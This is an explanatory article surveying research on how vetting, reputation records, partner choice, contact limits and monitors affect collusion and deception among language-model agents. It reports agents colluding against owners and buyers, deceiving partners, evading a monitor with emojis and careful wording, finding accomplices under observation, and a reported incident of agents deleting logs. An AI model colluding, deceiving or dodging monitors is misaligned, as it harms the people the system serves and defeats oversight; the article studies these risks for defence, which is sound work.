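# Vetting and Pairing AI Agents to Reduce Collusion and Deception

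## What are vetting and pairing meant to prevent?

Vetting and pairing are meant to reduce deception and collusion among language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program that puts a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in charge of a task. Software gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then turns the model's text reply into an action, such as sending a message, setting a price or changing a file. In a multi-agent system, two or more of these agents interact, and each may hold information the others lack and adapt to what the others do. The system's designer can test an agent before letting it in, which is vetting (or screening), and can decide which agents work together or check one another, which is pairing.

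In a software project, one agent might write code that a second agent must approve before it enters the product. Suppose the writer's change contains a hole that would let an outsider break in. The writer may describe the change as a routine clean-up, and the reviewer may approve it based on that description. This is deception, which means causing another agent or a person to hold a false belief that serves the deceiver's goal. Alternatively, the reviewer may find the hole and approve the change anyway, because the operator scores both agents on how many changes they complete. This is collusion, and it harms the project's owner.

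Deception and collusion leave the same flaw in the product, but they need different remedies. A more capable reviewer helps against deception but not against collusion, because a colluding reviewer already knows about the flaw.

### Collusion, cooperation and shared error

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Their standard example is collusion in markets, but they also count agents whose interests coincide from the start, if the designer does not want what the agents jointly pursue. They point out that several methods for making AI safe, such as having one system supervise another (as in the code reviewer example), depend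 on the systems not cooperating.

The word "unwanted" is imprecise. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise definition of collusion, which *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) restates in full. The definition compares two joint policies, each of which is a complete set of rules for how everyone acts. A policy is weakly collusive relative to another if at least two agents, the colluders, all receive higher payoffs under it while one or more victims all receive lower ones. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own behaviour alone. In the software project, the two policies are honest review and automatic approval. Under automatic approval, the two agents collect more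 credit and the owner, who must be counted as a player for the definition to apply, gets a worse product.

The definition here deliberately omits secrecy and intent, which most everyday definitions include. The harm is the same whether or not the agents hide what they are doing, and omitting intent means nobody has to settle whether a program can intend anything.

Rose and colleagues object that the definition requires known payoffs, and that it is unclear whether a language model has consistent preferences at all. Agents may also change roles, so a victim of collusion may later collude. In their main example, the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, no agent was worse off and the harm fell on an outsider. Rose and colleagues therefore look at actions that the operator classes as harmful, together with some communication between the agents, in a broad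 sense that includes observing one another's past actions.

A LessWrong post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, raises a different difficulty. Suppose a monitor catches an agent trying to hack a data centre and alerts a human, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the human gain while the agent loses, so a test based on payoffs alone would count the monitor as colluding. Some readers replied that secrecy separates collusion from cooperation, but secrecy is an imperfect test. Friends who secretly plan a surprise party are not colluding. People also called the Hugging Face attack collusion, although its investigators found little sign that the agents tried to evade humans. Another reader objected that those agents had schemed to delete logs.

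Comparing payoffs is therefore useful only after someone has decided whose losses count, and in a system with a designer, the system's purpose determines that. Collusion is then coordination that benefits the agents, or a goal they share, while undermining that purpose or harming other parties. For example, two agents that divide a programming job between them are cooperating, but if they agree to skip the tests, they are colluding.

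In tacit collusion, agents observe each other's actions and adapt until they reach an outcome that suits them all, without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Hammond and colleagues warn that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur for AI systems, whose communication can look very different from human communication.

Shared error is easy to mistake for collusion. Two reviewers that run on the same model may miss the same flaw simply because they learned from the same data. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call distinguishing coordination from mere correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents. One audit they suggest is to replay an episode under changed conditions. If one reviewer starts behaving differently, a colluding partner should eventually adjust, while a partner that only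 shares its blind spot will carry on as before.

### A game for measuring tacit collusion

Much of the experimental work on tacit collusion uses a repeated pricing game. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) runs a version with language models in which four sellers each offer one product that costs 1.00 to make. In each round, they simultaneously set prices from 0 to 5. Each agent sees prices and its own sales and profit from the last 20 rounds, and is instructed to maximise profit over the long run. The agents cannot exchange messages and do not know when the game ends.

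Sales follow a fixed formula. A seller with price p gets a weight w = e^((2 − p)/0.25), and its sales are w / (1 + the sum of all four sellers' weights). The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A cheaper seller therefore takes some, but not all, of its rivals' customers, and when all four prices are high, more customers buy nothing.

Two benchmarks follow. If each seller chooses the best price for itself given what the others charge, all four settle at 1.33 and earn 0.0815 a round. If they priced as a single monopoly they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.2011 each. The collusion index places an observed profit between these points:

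collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the sellers earn 0.15 on average, the index is (0.15 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.0685 / 0.1196, which is about 0.57. The sellers have captured a little over half of the extra profit a perfect cartel would bring them.

The index is based on profits, so it can be low even when prices are very high. If all four sellers charged 2.80, well above the monopoly price, so many customers would leave that each seller would earn only about 0.063. The index would be about −0.15, which would wrongly suggest fierce competition. For this reason, Lee also reports an index based on prices.

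A high index does not prove collusion either. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work distinguishes high algorithmic prices in general from those that several firms' behaviour jointly sustains. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found the second kind in simulations of paired learning algorithms. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, so that a one-round price cut was no longer profitable. Where such punishments did not support the high prices, a price cut was profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent, so high prices can apparently persist because there is little to gain from cutting them.

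*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language model pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above that level the prices were.

### Four things collusion needs

Idowu and colleagues list the conditions economists associate with stable cartels. The members are few, meet repeatedly and can see one another's moves. The gains from colluding are large, and entry is hard for newcomers. Members can detect and punish cheating, while outside supervision is weak. For the design of agent systems, these conditions can be reduced to a willing partner, a common plan, a reason not to defect, and no detection.

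A willing partner is one whose behaviour completes the arrangement, whatever the reason for that behaviour. Petrol stations in Germany are a real-world example. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which pricing software raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations. Lee adds that margins did not rise when only one of the two stations had adopted the software.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) isolated this condition in a bluffing card game. They offered agents either a private channel or private hints, and told them that this secret advantage was unfair to the other players. The advantage worked only if the partner the agent chose also accepted. Ten of twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but only 3% of its offers led to an alliance because 97% of the time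 it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused.

Screening for a reliable refuser looks promising because one blocked nearly everything, but the refusals may depend on wording. When the experimenters described the same tools in neutral words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. A screening test that uses the word "unfair" may therefore measure how a model reacts to that word rather than whether it would use the tools.

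Agents can easily form a common plan if they can talk. Without messages, they have to settle on the same price or division of the market independently, and predict how the others will respond if one of them deviates. Lee points out that both tasks should be easier when the agents share the same decision rule, which is the argument for mixing models.

The pricing game shows most clearly why a seller would not defect. A seller that drops its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round instead of 0.20. If the rivals never react, it should undercut them every round. But if they respond by dropping to the competitive price, the defector earns about 0.08 a round from then on instead of 0.20, and within two such rounds it loses more than it gained from the price cut. High prices last because the sellers expect to meet again, so a seller that knows it is about to leave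 has no such reason to keep its price high.

An operator who sees collusion can stop it, but reading the agents' messages may not be enough to see it. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, collusion arose without instructions, and the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Each intervention works by removing one or two of these conditions.

| Intervention | Condition under attack | Intended effect |
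|---|---|---|
| Screening | Willing partner | Agents that accept collusive offers in tests never enter |
| Choice of partner by record | Willing partner | Agents with a history of misconduct find nobody to work with |
| Contact restriction | Common plan, reason not to defect | Agents cannot agree on terms or see who broke them |
| Mixing models | Common plan | Agents are less likely to arrive at the same plan independently |
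| Rotation of partners | Reason not to defect | Punishment loses its force when partners will not meet again |
| Checkers | No detection | Another agent looks for the false claim or the rigged result |

Records and checkers can also help agents collude. A record that exposes a cheat to honest agents also lets colluders see who kept their side of an arrangement, and a checker may make a side deal with the agent it checks. Screening, records and checkers are the main defenses against deception, since a liar needs neither an accomplice nor a shared plan with its victim.

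### What human practice suggests, and how much of it has a test behind it

Idowu and colleagues sort human defences against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose counterparts for AI agents in each category. Vetting and pairing fall mostly under market design and governance. Their proposals include steadily adding new agents, randomly reshuffling groups, changing pseudonyms, restricting messages to task-relevant content, mixing underlying models and rotating the overseer agents. They class excluding agents caught colluding as a sanction.

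The precedents from human markets are reasonably good. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering low-cost plans, but launched cheap brands of their own after a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. When the European Commission suspected container shipping lines of price signalling, it made them stop publishing non-binding announcements of future prices. But a company facing a new competitor is very different from a language model facing a new partner, and the paper reports few experiments that show whether these precedents apply to language models.

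Chica and co-authors studied learning algorithms that set prices for competing platforms. They added a penalty for prices above the market average, and measured collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. This is strong evidence for changing incentives, which is neither vetting nor pairing. Keppo and co-authors found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and when their algorithms differed. This finding is relevant to pairing, though Lee's markets of mixed models did not show that mixing alone lowers collusion. Foxabbott and colleagues also report success with three interventions, in what Hammond and colleagues describe as toy games.

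Idowu and colleagues give a rationale and references for the inflow of new agents, the pseudonyms, the restricted message formats and the rotating overseers, but they report no measured drop in collusion. They warn that a developer can alter an excluded model slightly and send it back under a new name, which erases its record and undoes the exclusion. They add that restricting messages hinders legitimate teamwork and may cut off an agent that would otherwise have reported the collusion.

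## Does it help when agents choose partners by their record?

An agent's record, unlike a screening test, keeps growing after the agent starts work. If other agents can read the record and refuse to work with known liars, an agent risks losing future work each time it lies, which is how reputation is supposed to deter deception. For example, a reviewer misled by a code-writing agent can decline its next change, and so can any other reviewer who hears about it. It is much less clear whether reputation also deters collusion, because agents that are free to choose their partners can also use these records to find liars to work with.

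### When a lie costs more than it earns

Suppose an agent sells research reports to other agents. An honest report earns it a profit of 2. A fabricated report earns 3, because the agent skips the work. Once buyers learn of a fabrication, they offer the agent only minor jobs that earn 1. After each job there is an 80% chance of another, so the agent can expect 4 more jobs on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4). Fabricating a report earns the agent an extra 1 today but loses it 1 on each of those later jobs, an expected loss of 4, so honesty is more profitable.

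If δ is the chance that another job follows, the general condition is:

one-off gain < δ / (1 − δ) × loss on each later job

In the example, honesty is no longer the better strategy once δ falls below 0.5. An agent that its operator creates for a single task and then deletes has a δ close to zero, so a record attached to that agent cannot deter it. The record would have to be attached to something that lasts longer, such as the operator.

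Unlike a victim of open cheating, a victim of deception may never find out. If buyers detect only one fabrication in five, the expected loss in the example drops from 4 to 0.8. This is less than the gain of 1, so lying is again the better choice for the liar. Reputation therefore cannot replace checking, but it increases how much a liar loses when a check succeeds.

### New names and bought praise

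An agent that can change its name can escape its record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyzes how this harms everyone else in settings such as internet auctions and forums, where a new identity is easy to create.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name.

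With permanent names, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else, as long as no more than half the players leave each round. Cheating raises a player's payoff by 1 in that round, but in the next round the cheat has to cooperate with a partner that defects, and gets −1 instead of 1.

If agents can freely take new names, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players exploit them some of the time, which they accept in order to earn a good reputation. A cheat who starts over then loses as much as it gained by cheating. The treatment has to be quite harsh. If 10% of players leave each round, their formula has established players exploit newcomers in about 58% of encounters.

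The loss from distrusting newcomers, as a share of what full cooperation would bring, is α / (2 − α), where α is the proportion of players that leave each round. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would avoid little of the loss, because in a large population somebody defects by accident in almost every round.

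An entry fee high enough to deter a rich cheat from buying new names would also keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person one permanent pseudonym per setting. Cryptography lets the intermediary sign the pseudonym without seeing it, so people stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new name. Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly blame disposable online identities, rather than anonymity, for the lack of accountability. They propose in-person gatherings where each person gets one virtual identity.

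One program can run as thousands of copies, so a rule of one identity per agent would achieve little. Tying every agent to a verified operator would do more. Idowu and colleagues fear that an operator could slightly alter an excluded model and rename it, but under this rule the operator would still carry its old record.

Spare identities can also inflate a record. Ford and Strauss mention people who stuff online ballot boxes by opening extra accounts, and an operator with twenty agents could have them all rate one another highly. Colluding agents with different owners can do the same. Friedman and Resnick leave the reliability of ratings out of their model, but they describe an eBay seller who, after a mishap, sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. They add that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently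 because users feared getting it in return.

A log of what agents did is harder to corrupt than a collection of opinions. But two colluders can still build a spotless log by dealing honestly with each other on small jobs, then cheat when a large job makes it worthwhile.

### Records in experiments with language models

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results, in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). They ran groups of 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and described some agents as public-spirited and others as self-interested. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep that partner. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents.

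The agents faced three situations. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Another was a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, which is the closest to deception, an agent promised an investor a share of the proceeds and received the investor's money, which then doubled. The agent could then keep or break its promise.

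The table gives the rates of cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These are very large effects. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off the defectors. Gossip contributed little, and in the energy-saving programme about 90% of it was positive, so the agents rarely used it to warn one another. The scarcity of warnings hardly matters in a group of 20, where agents soon have first-hand experience of each other, but it could matter a great deal in a large market of strangers.

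The experiment does not show that choosing partners produced the improvement, because none of its four conditions kept the reputations while assigning partners at random. Agents with the reputation system also wrote down how others probably saw them, and that alone may have made them behave better.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test records with random partners in *CoopEval*, and the results were much weaker. They used five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games that tempt players to exploit each other, and the researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. Under "repetition", an agent met the same partner every time. Under "reputation", it met a random new partner each round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. After each round there was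 an 80% chance of another, which by the condition above is more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), agents that met only once scored 0.07. The score was 0.59 with repetition and 0.32 with reputation. When agents also had information about their partner's earlier partners, the reputation score fell to 0.23. The margins on these averages are wide, about ±0.14 for both repetition and the simpler form of reputation, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

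The drop from 0.32 to 0.23 is surprising because the additional information should help agents work out why a partner defected. An agent that defected last round may have been exploiting an honest partner or punishing a cheat, and other agents can't tell which from its own record alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that sufficiently detailed records can sustain full cooperation among rational players. But they also show that universal defection remains stable under the same rules, and their agents often ended up close to universal defection.

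The agents' behaviour towards different records helps to explain why. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, so they did punish bad records. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history at all. If a good record brings no better treatment than a blank one, an agent has little reason to earn it. The models also cooperated somewhat more when the experimenters lowered the chance of further rounds, which is the opposite of what theory predicts, so they were evidently not weighing future losses as the condition assumes.

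Agents in *CoopEval* had to play whoever came next and could respond to a bad record only by defecting, so its results do not show that choosing partners by record fails. In the study by Ren and colleagues, agents could leave, and some were public-spirited from the start. Any of these differences might explain the gap between 0.32 and cooperation above 90%. An experiment that gave the same models the same records, with and without the right to refuse a partner, would settle much of this.

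In *CoopEval*, two other arrangements did better than either form of contact. Agents scored 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions.

### Remembering who told the truth

Both of these studies mostly recorded whether an agent had cooperated, whereas *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether it had told the truth. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents, each with about five neighbours, spent up to 40 turns building industry and weapons, attacking one another and drawing on a shared natural resource, the "biosphere". If it ran out, everyone lost. Agents announced in advance whom they would attack, if anyone, and an announcement counted as false if the agent then did something else. In some runs, each agent saw a summary of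 how truthful each neighbour's past announcements had been.

With this memory, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54%, and from 46% to 61% in runs where the instructions explicitly allowed lying. The share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 13% to zero, but the number of attacks barely changed.

The increase in biosphere survival is weak evidence that the memory made agents more honest. Without the memory, explicit permission to lie also increased the share of the biosphere that survived, from 40% to 46%, so survival can improve without any gain in truthfulness. The memory may have helped agents ignore false announcements, or it may have made announcements more accurate. Only the second would mean that reputation deters lying.

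### Trusting the right source

A record of truthfulness is useful only if agents can tell who lied. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests this with the company's Claude models. A listening agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of several routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of this world, and one lied at a fixed rate. The experimenters never told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said.

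The gap in accuracy between the models widened as the bad scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5, the best of them, still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the weakest models, from the Sonnet line, fell to about 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that drops a scout as soon as two others contradict it. The rule doesn't require insight into anyone's motives, but it does require several sources that report on the same facts, which a designer can arrange through pairing.

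A second experiment shows why more suspicion does not always help. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent each favored the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

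In such a group, the agent with the decisive fact is the only dissenter, and the others have to believe it for the group to succeed. Some groups may have failed because that agent never pressed its point, so distrust may not be the only cause of the low scores. Still, Anthropic sensibly concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the circumstances. Making agents more suspicious in general would help them against the lying scout but hurt them here, and making them more trusting would do the reverse.

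How a reputation system scores statements matters a great deal. If agents lose standing whenever the majority contradicts them, an honest agent with unusual information will soon look like a liar. The rule that drops a contradicted scout has the same weakness when two scouts share a mistake. Scoring statements against what later turns out to be true is safer, but it takes longer and is impossible for claims that nobody checks.

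### When dishonest agents choose each other

So far the liar's partner has been its victim, with every reason to leave. In collusion, the partner gains too, and the condition that keeps the report seller honest can also hold a cartel together. By the same formula, staying loyal to the cartel in Lee's pricing game is better for a seller whenever the chance of another round is above about 54%, because a seller that undercuts gains about 0.14 once and then loses about 0.12 a round to retaliation. The formula applies whether or not the cooperation is good for customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their own methods for promoting cooperation could also promote collusion.

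Free choice may also let colluders find one another. Gross, Leib and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Free Riding*, tested this with 372 people in Amsterdam. Participants worked in pairs. One saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number. The other saw that report and a separate roll, then reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each person earned half the reported number in euros on top of a fixed fee. An honest pair could expect an extra €0.29 each per round, while a pair that always reported two sixes earned an extra €3 each per round.

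The participants knew that the money from false matches came out of a planned donation to charity. The experimenters could see every roll, so they knew who had lied. Joint lying here is a clear case of collusion against the charity.

The task lasted 30 rounds. After every three rounds, 160 participants could choose whether to stay with their partner or switch. Another 160 had to switch, and 52 kept the same partner throughout. Among those who could choose, dishonest participants looked for a partner who would also lie, and honest participants tended to stay with partners who lied. The honest participants reported their own rolls truthfully and collected their share when their partner lied, which Gross and colleagues call "ethical free riding".

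Liars in this experiment therefore found partners easily. Other liars wanted a partner who lied, and honest people tolerated one because they profited from the lies. Neither group had any reason to act in the charity's interest.

In a poster on the experiment, Leib (2017) reports that free choice of partners led to better coordinated and more profitable lying than forced switching. Pairs that had to stay together also coordinated well. Stable collusion can therefore come from free choice or from long contact with an assigned partner. Rotation is meant to prevent that long contact, but it also removes some of the repeated dealing that makes reputation work.

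Partner choice can bring liars together only if the group contains liars, and how often people lie in such games varies. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* describes an earlier dice experiment, since replicated, in which pairs reported more matches than honest rolls would produce. But *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* found no significant cheating in its version of the basic two-person game. Its participants mostly studied biology and psychology, whereas those in the original experiment studied economics, which may explain the difference.

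It is uncertain whether language models sort themselves in the same way. In Zeng and Rudzicz's card game, GPT-4.1 was free to choose its partner and nearly always picked the one that refused to cheat. But in *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some models can identify a willing partner among strangers even while a monitor reads the conversation. A public record of which agents had turned down improper offers could help honest agents find trustworthy partners, and might also help an agent like GPT-4.1 find an accomplice by showing it which partners to avoid.

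The designer can reduce this risk by not letting the agents keep the record or choose their own partners. In the software project, the writer and the reviewer both gain from a bad approval, so neither will mark the other down for it. The project's owner, who bears the loss, can record which approved changes later turn out to be faulty. If the owner also uses that record to assign reviewers, instead of letting writers pick their own, a reviewer known for approving faulty changes will get less work rather than more.

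## Does limiting who can talk to whom reduce collusion?

An owner who assigns two reviewers to the same code change can also prevent them from exchanging messages with each other or with the code's writer. If the reviewers want to pass off a faulty change as sound, they then have to give consistent accounts of it without coordinating. Detectives question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. The suspects may have rehearsed an alibi, but they can't have rehearsed every detail, so they may answer an unexpected question differently.

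### What a verifier gains from separation

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) formalized this idea in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. A verifier must decide whether a statement is true. It can make random choices, but its computing time is limited to a polynomial (such as the square or the cube) of the statement's length. Two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince it that the statement is true, and they will lie if that helps. They can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questions start, they can't send each other messages or see the other's exchange with the verifier. The verifier must accept a true statement with a probability above 2/3 if the provers are honest, and a false one with a probability below 1/3 whatever the provers do. Repeating the procedure can make both kinds of error as rare as needed.

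In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe a simple way to catch a lie when a proof is so long that the verifier can sample only a few entries. If the provers had to write down every entry in advance, a sample from the proof of a false statement would almost certainly contain a mistake. A prover who answers questions live can avoid this by adapting each answer to the earlier questions. The verifier therefore puts all its questions to one prover and asks the other just one of them, chosen at random. The second prover has no earlier questions to adapt to, so its possible answers amount to a fixed list. To get a false statement accepted, the first prover has to depart from that list at least once, and the verifier may pick a question where their answers differ.

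With 100 questions, the chance of catching the liars in a single round is about 1 in 100. But over 1,000 rounds, their chance of escaping every time is about 0.99^1000, or 0.004%.

With one prover, the verifier can check answers to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Babai and colleagues prove that with two separated provers, it can check answers to problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Most theorists believe this second class of problems is much larger, but nobody has proved that it is larger at all. The second class certainly includes problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Adding a third prover does not let the verifier check any more problems.

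All of this depends on the provers having no contact during the questioning. If the second prover could ask for its partner's answer, it would repeat it, and the verifier would in effect be questioning a single prover. Even a delay before an answer could carry a signal, so the verifier must fix the timing of messages in advance. Contact at other times is less dangerous. The provers can plan together beforehand, and in the check described above they can even talk between repetitions, because they don't know which question comes next.

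Designers of agent systems can borrow only part of this result. Two colluding reviewers who are asked whether a change is safe can both say yes without any contact. Separation exposes them only if the questions are unpredictable and a false account is hard to keep consistent, for example if each reviewer has to work out what the program would do with a randomly chosen input. Even then, a contradiction doesn't prove collusion, since an honest reviewer can make a mistake. In a market, nobody is questioning the sellers, so the purpose of separation is to stop them from agreeing on a plan.

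### Private channels inside a cooperating team

If contact helps agents collude, giving two members of a team a private channel should make collusion more common. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this. In its main setting, agents acting for software engineers divide up a list of tasks. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours. The agents discuss the work on a public board, then each claims one task or skips. The team gains points for finishing many tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points for costly assignments and for two agents claiming the same task.

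Because the score follows a formula, Nakamura and colleagues can calculate the best possible team score. The team's regret is the gap between that score and the actual one. An individual agent's regret is how much it could have gained by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same. To measure collusion, they subtract the average regret of the suspected colluders from that of the other agents. If the suspected pair's average regret is 2 and the other agents' is 5, the pair has a "coalition advantage" of 3. A language model also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

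The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs on the same problems without the channel. Across 19 models, the collusion rating rose by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no reliable effect on what the agents did. Advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, barely more than the half expected by chance.

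Even the rise in the rating may overstate the problem. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. This could be ordinary cooperation. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

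Some models may still take the opportunity to collude. With GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers ran 50 problems instead of 10, and the channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Instructions seem to matter more than the communication channel. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage.

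The value of a private channel also depends on who uses it. In a second setting, agents ran hospital departments, and one agent, the provisioner, distributed scarce supplies. The researchers told some agents to pursue hidden aims. Coalitions that included the provisioner usually achieved them, whereas coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. When the aim was to damage the whole system, coalitions with the provisioner raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with under 0.10 in normal operation. A designer who can't supervise every conversation should therefore first supervise the agents that control shared resources.

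### Fewer links also mean fewer cross-checks

Cutting links between agents can make deception easier. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in a third setting, where agents scheduled meetings and some spread false claims that a colleague was away all week. When each liar picked a different victim, few agents believed the claims in networks where everyone could talk to everyone, or where a central agent connected all the others. In both networks, no agent was more than two steps from any other, so honest agents could compare what they had heard. When several liars repeated the same claim about one victim, belief in it rose roughly in line with the number of liars in most networks, so links help honest agents only if enough of the messages they carry are true.

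In the task-sharing game, too, teams in which everyone could talk to everyone performed better and seemed less susceptible to unprompted collusion than teams with fewer links. But no layout protected against every tactic. When colluders running on GPT-4o mini claimed to be in charge, their regret fell from 8.2 to 3.1 in a network with a central agent but rose from 3.6 to 9.4 in a randomly connected one. Nakamura and colleagues attribute such failed attempts to colluders pursuing the same task. Most of these comparisons used only five random starts, so the exact ranking of networks is not very reliable.

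Two other measures left the agents free to talk, and both worked well. In one, a monitor read the private channel and posted any deals about tasks on the public board. Over 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, this cut their coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. However, the monitor had to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even if it affected no one else, so it would also expose harmless teamwork. Google DeepMind recommends giving agents open, monitored channels for similar reasons.

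For the other measure, aimed at deception, the researchers showed every agent a tamper-proof record of when the victim was available. The liars sent about as many false messages as before, but the share of cases in which an agent believed them fell from 8 in 40 to none. This works for claims that a reliable record can settle, such as whether a colleague is free, but often not for claims about the quality of a design.

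### Message limits in a market

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested a ban on messages and a limit on their length. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Whenever a buyer's bid met or exceeded a seller's asking price, they traded midway between the two prices. In some conditions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

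| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) |
| Messages, with oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) |
| Messages, with oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices and gradually brought their prices into line with one another, but it is doubtful that they benefited. The intervals for the first two conditions overlap, and the sellers' total profit was lower with messages ($451 a session) than without ($613), although the $613 figure is very uncertain. These averages imply roughly 40 trades a session with messages and 80 without. The sellers coordinated on prices that buyers often refused to pay, so they may not have colluded successfully under the payoff-based definition of collusion.

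Sellers under oversight were told in their instructions that a monitor was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licence to trade. If the monitor gave the messages its top score for collusion, all sellers were limited to five characters per message from then on. They still tried to coordinate, using emojis and single symbols such as a downward arrow. One seller planned its wording to seem open to sharing information without hinting at price fixing.

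Prices nevertheless fell to $86.24. The message limit alone probably can't explain this, because prices were no lower when sellers had no messages. The warning and the threat of losing a licence may have caused much of the drop, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test these measures separately.

Oversight made practically no difference to prices when the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them unless they kept their profit margins healthy. Some of the price increase may not have been collusion, since each seller now had its own reason to refuse a low offer. Either way, limiting messages did little for buyers when sellers were under this pressure.

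### When sellers can see each other's prices

AI sellers may not need to message one another to collude. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight Claude agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

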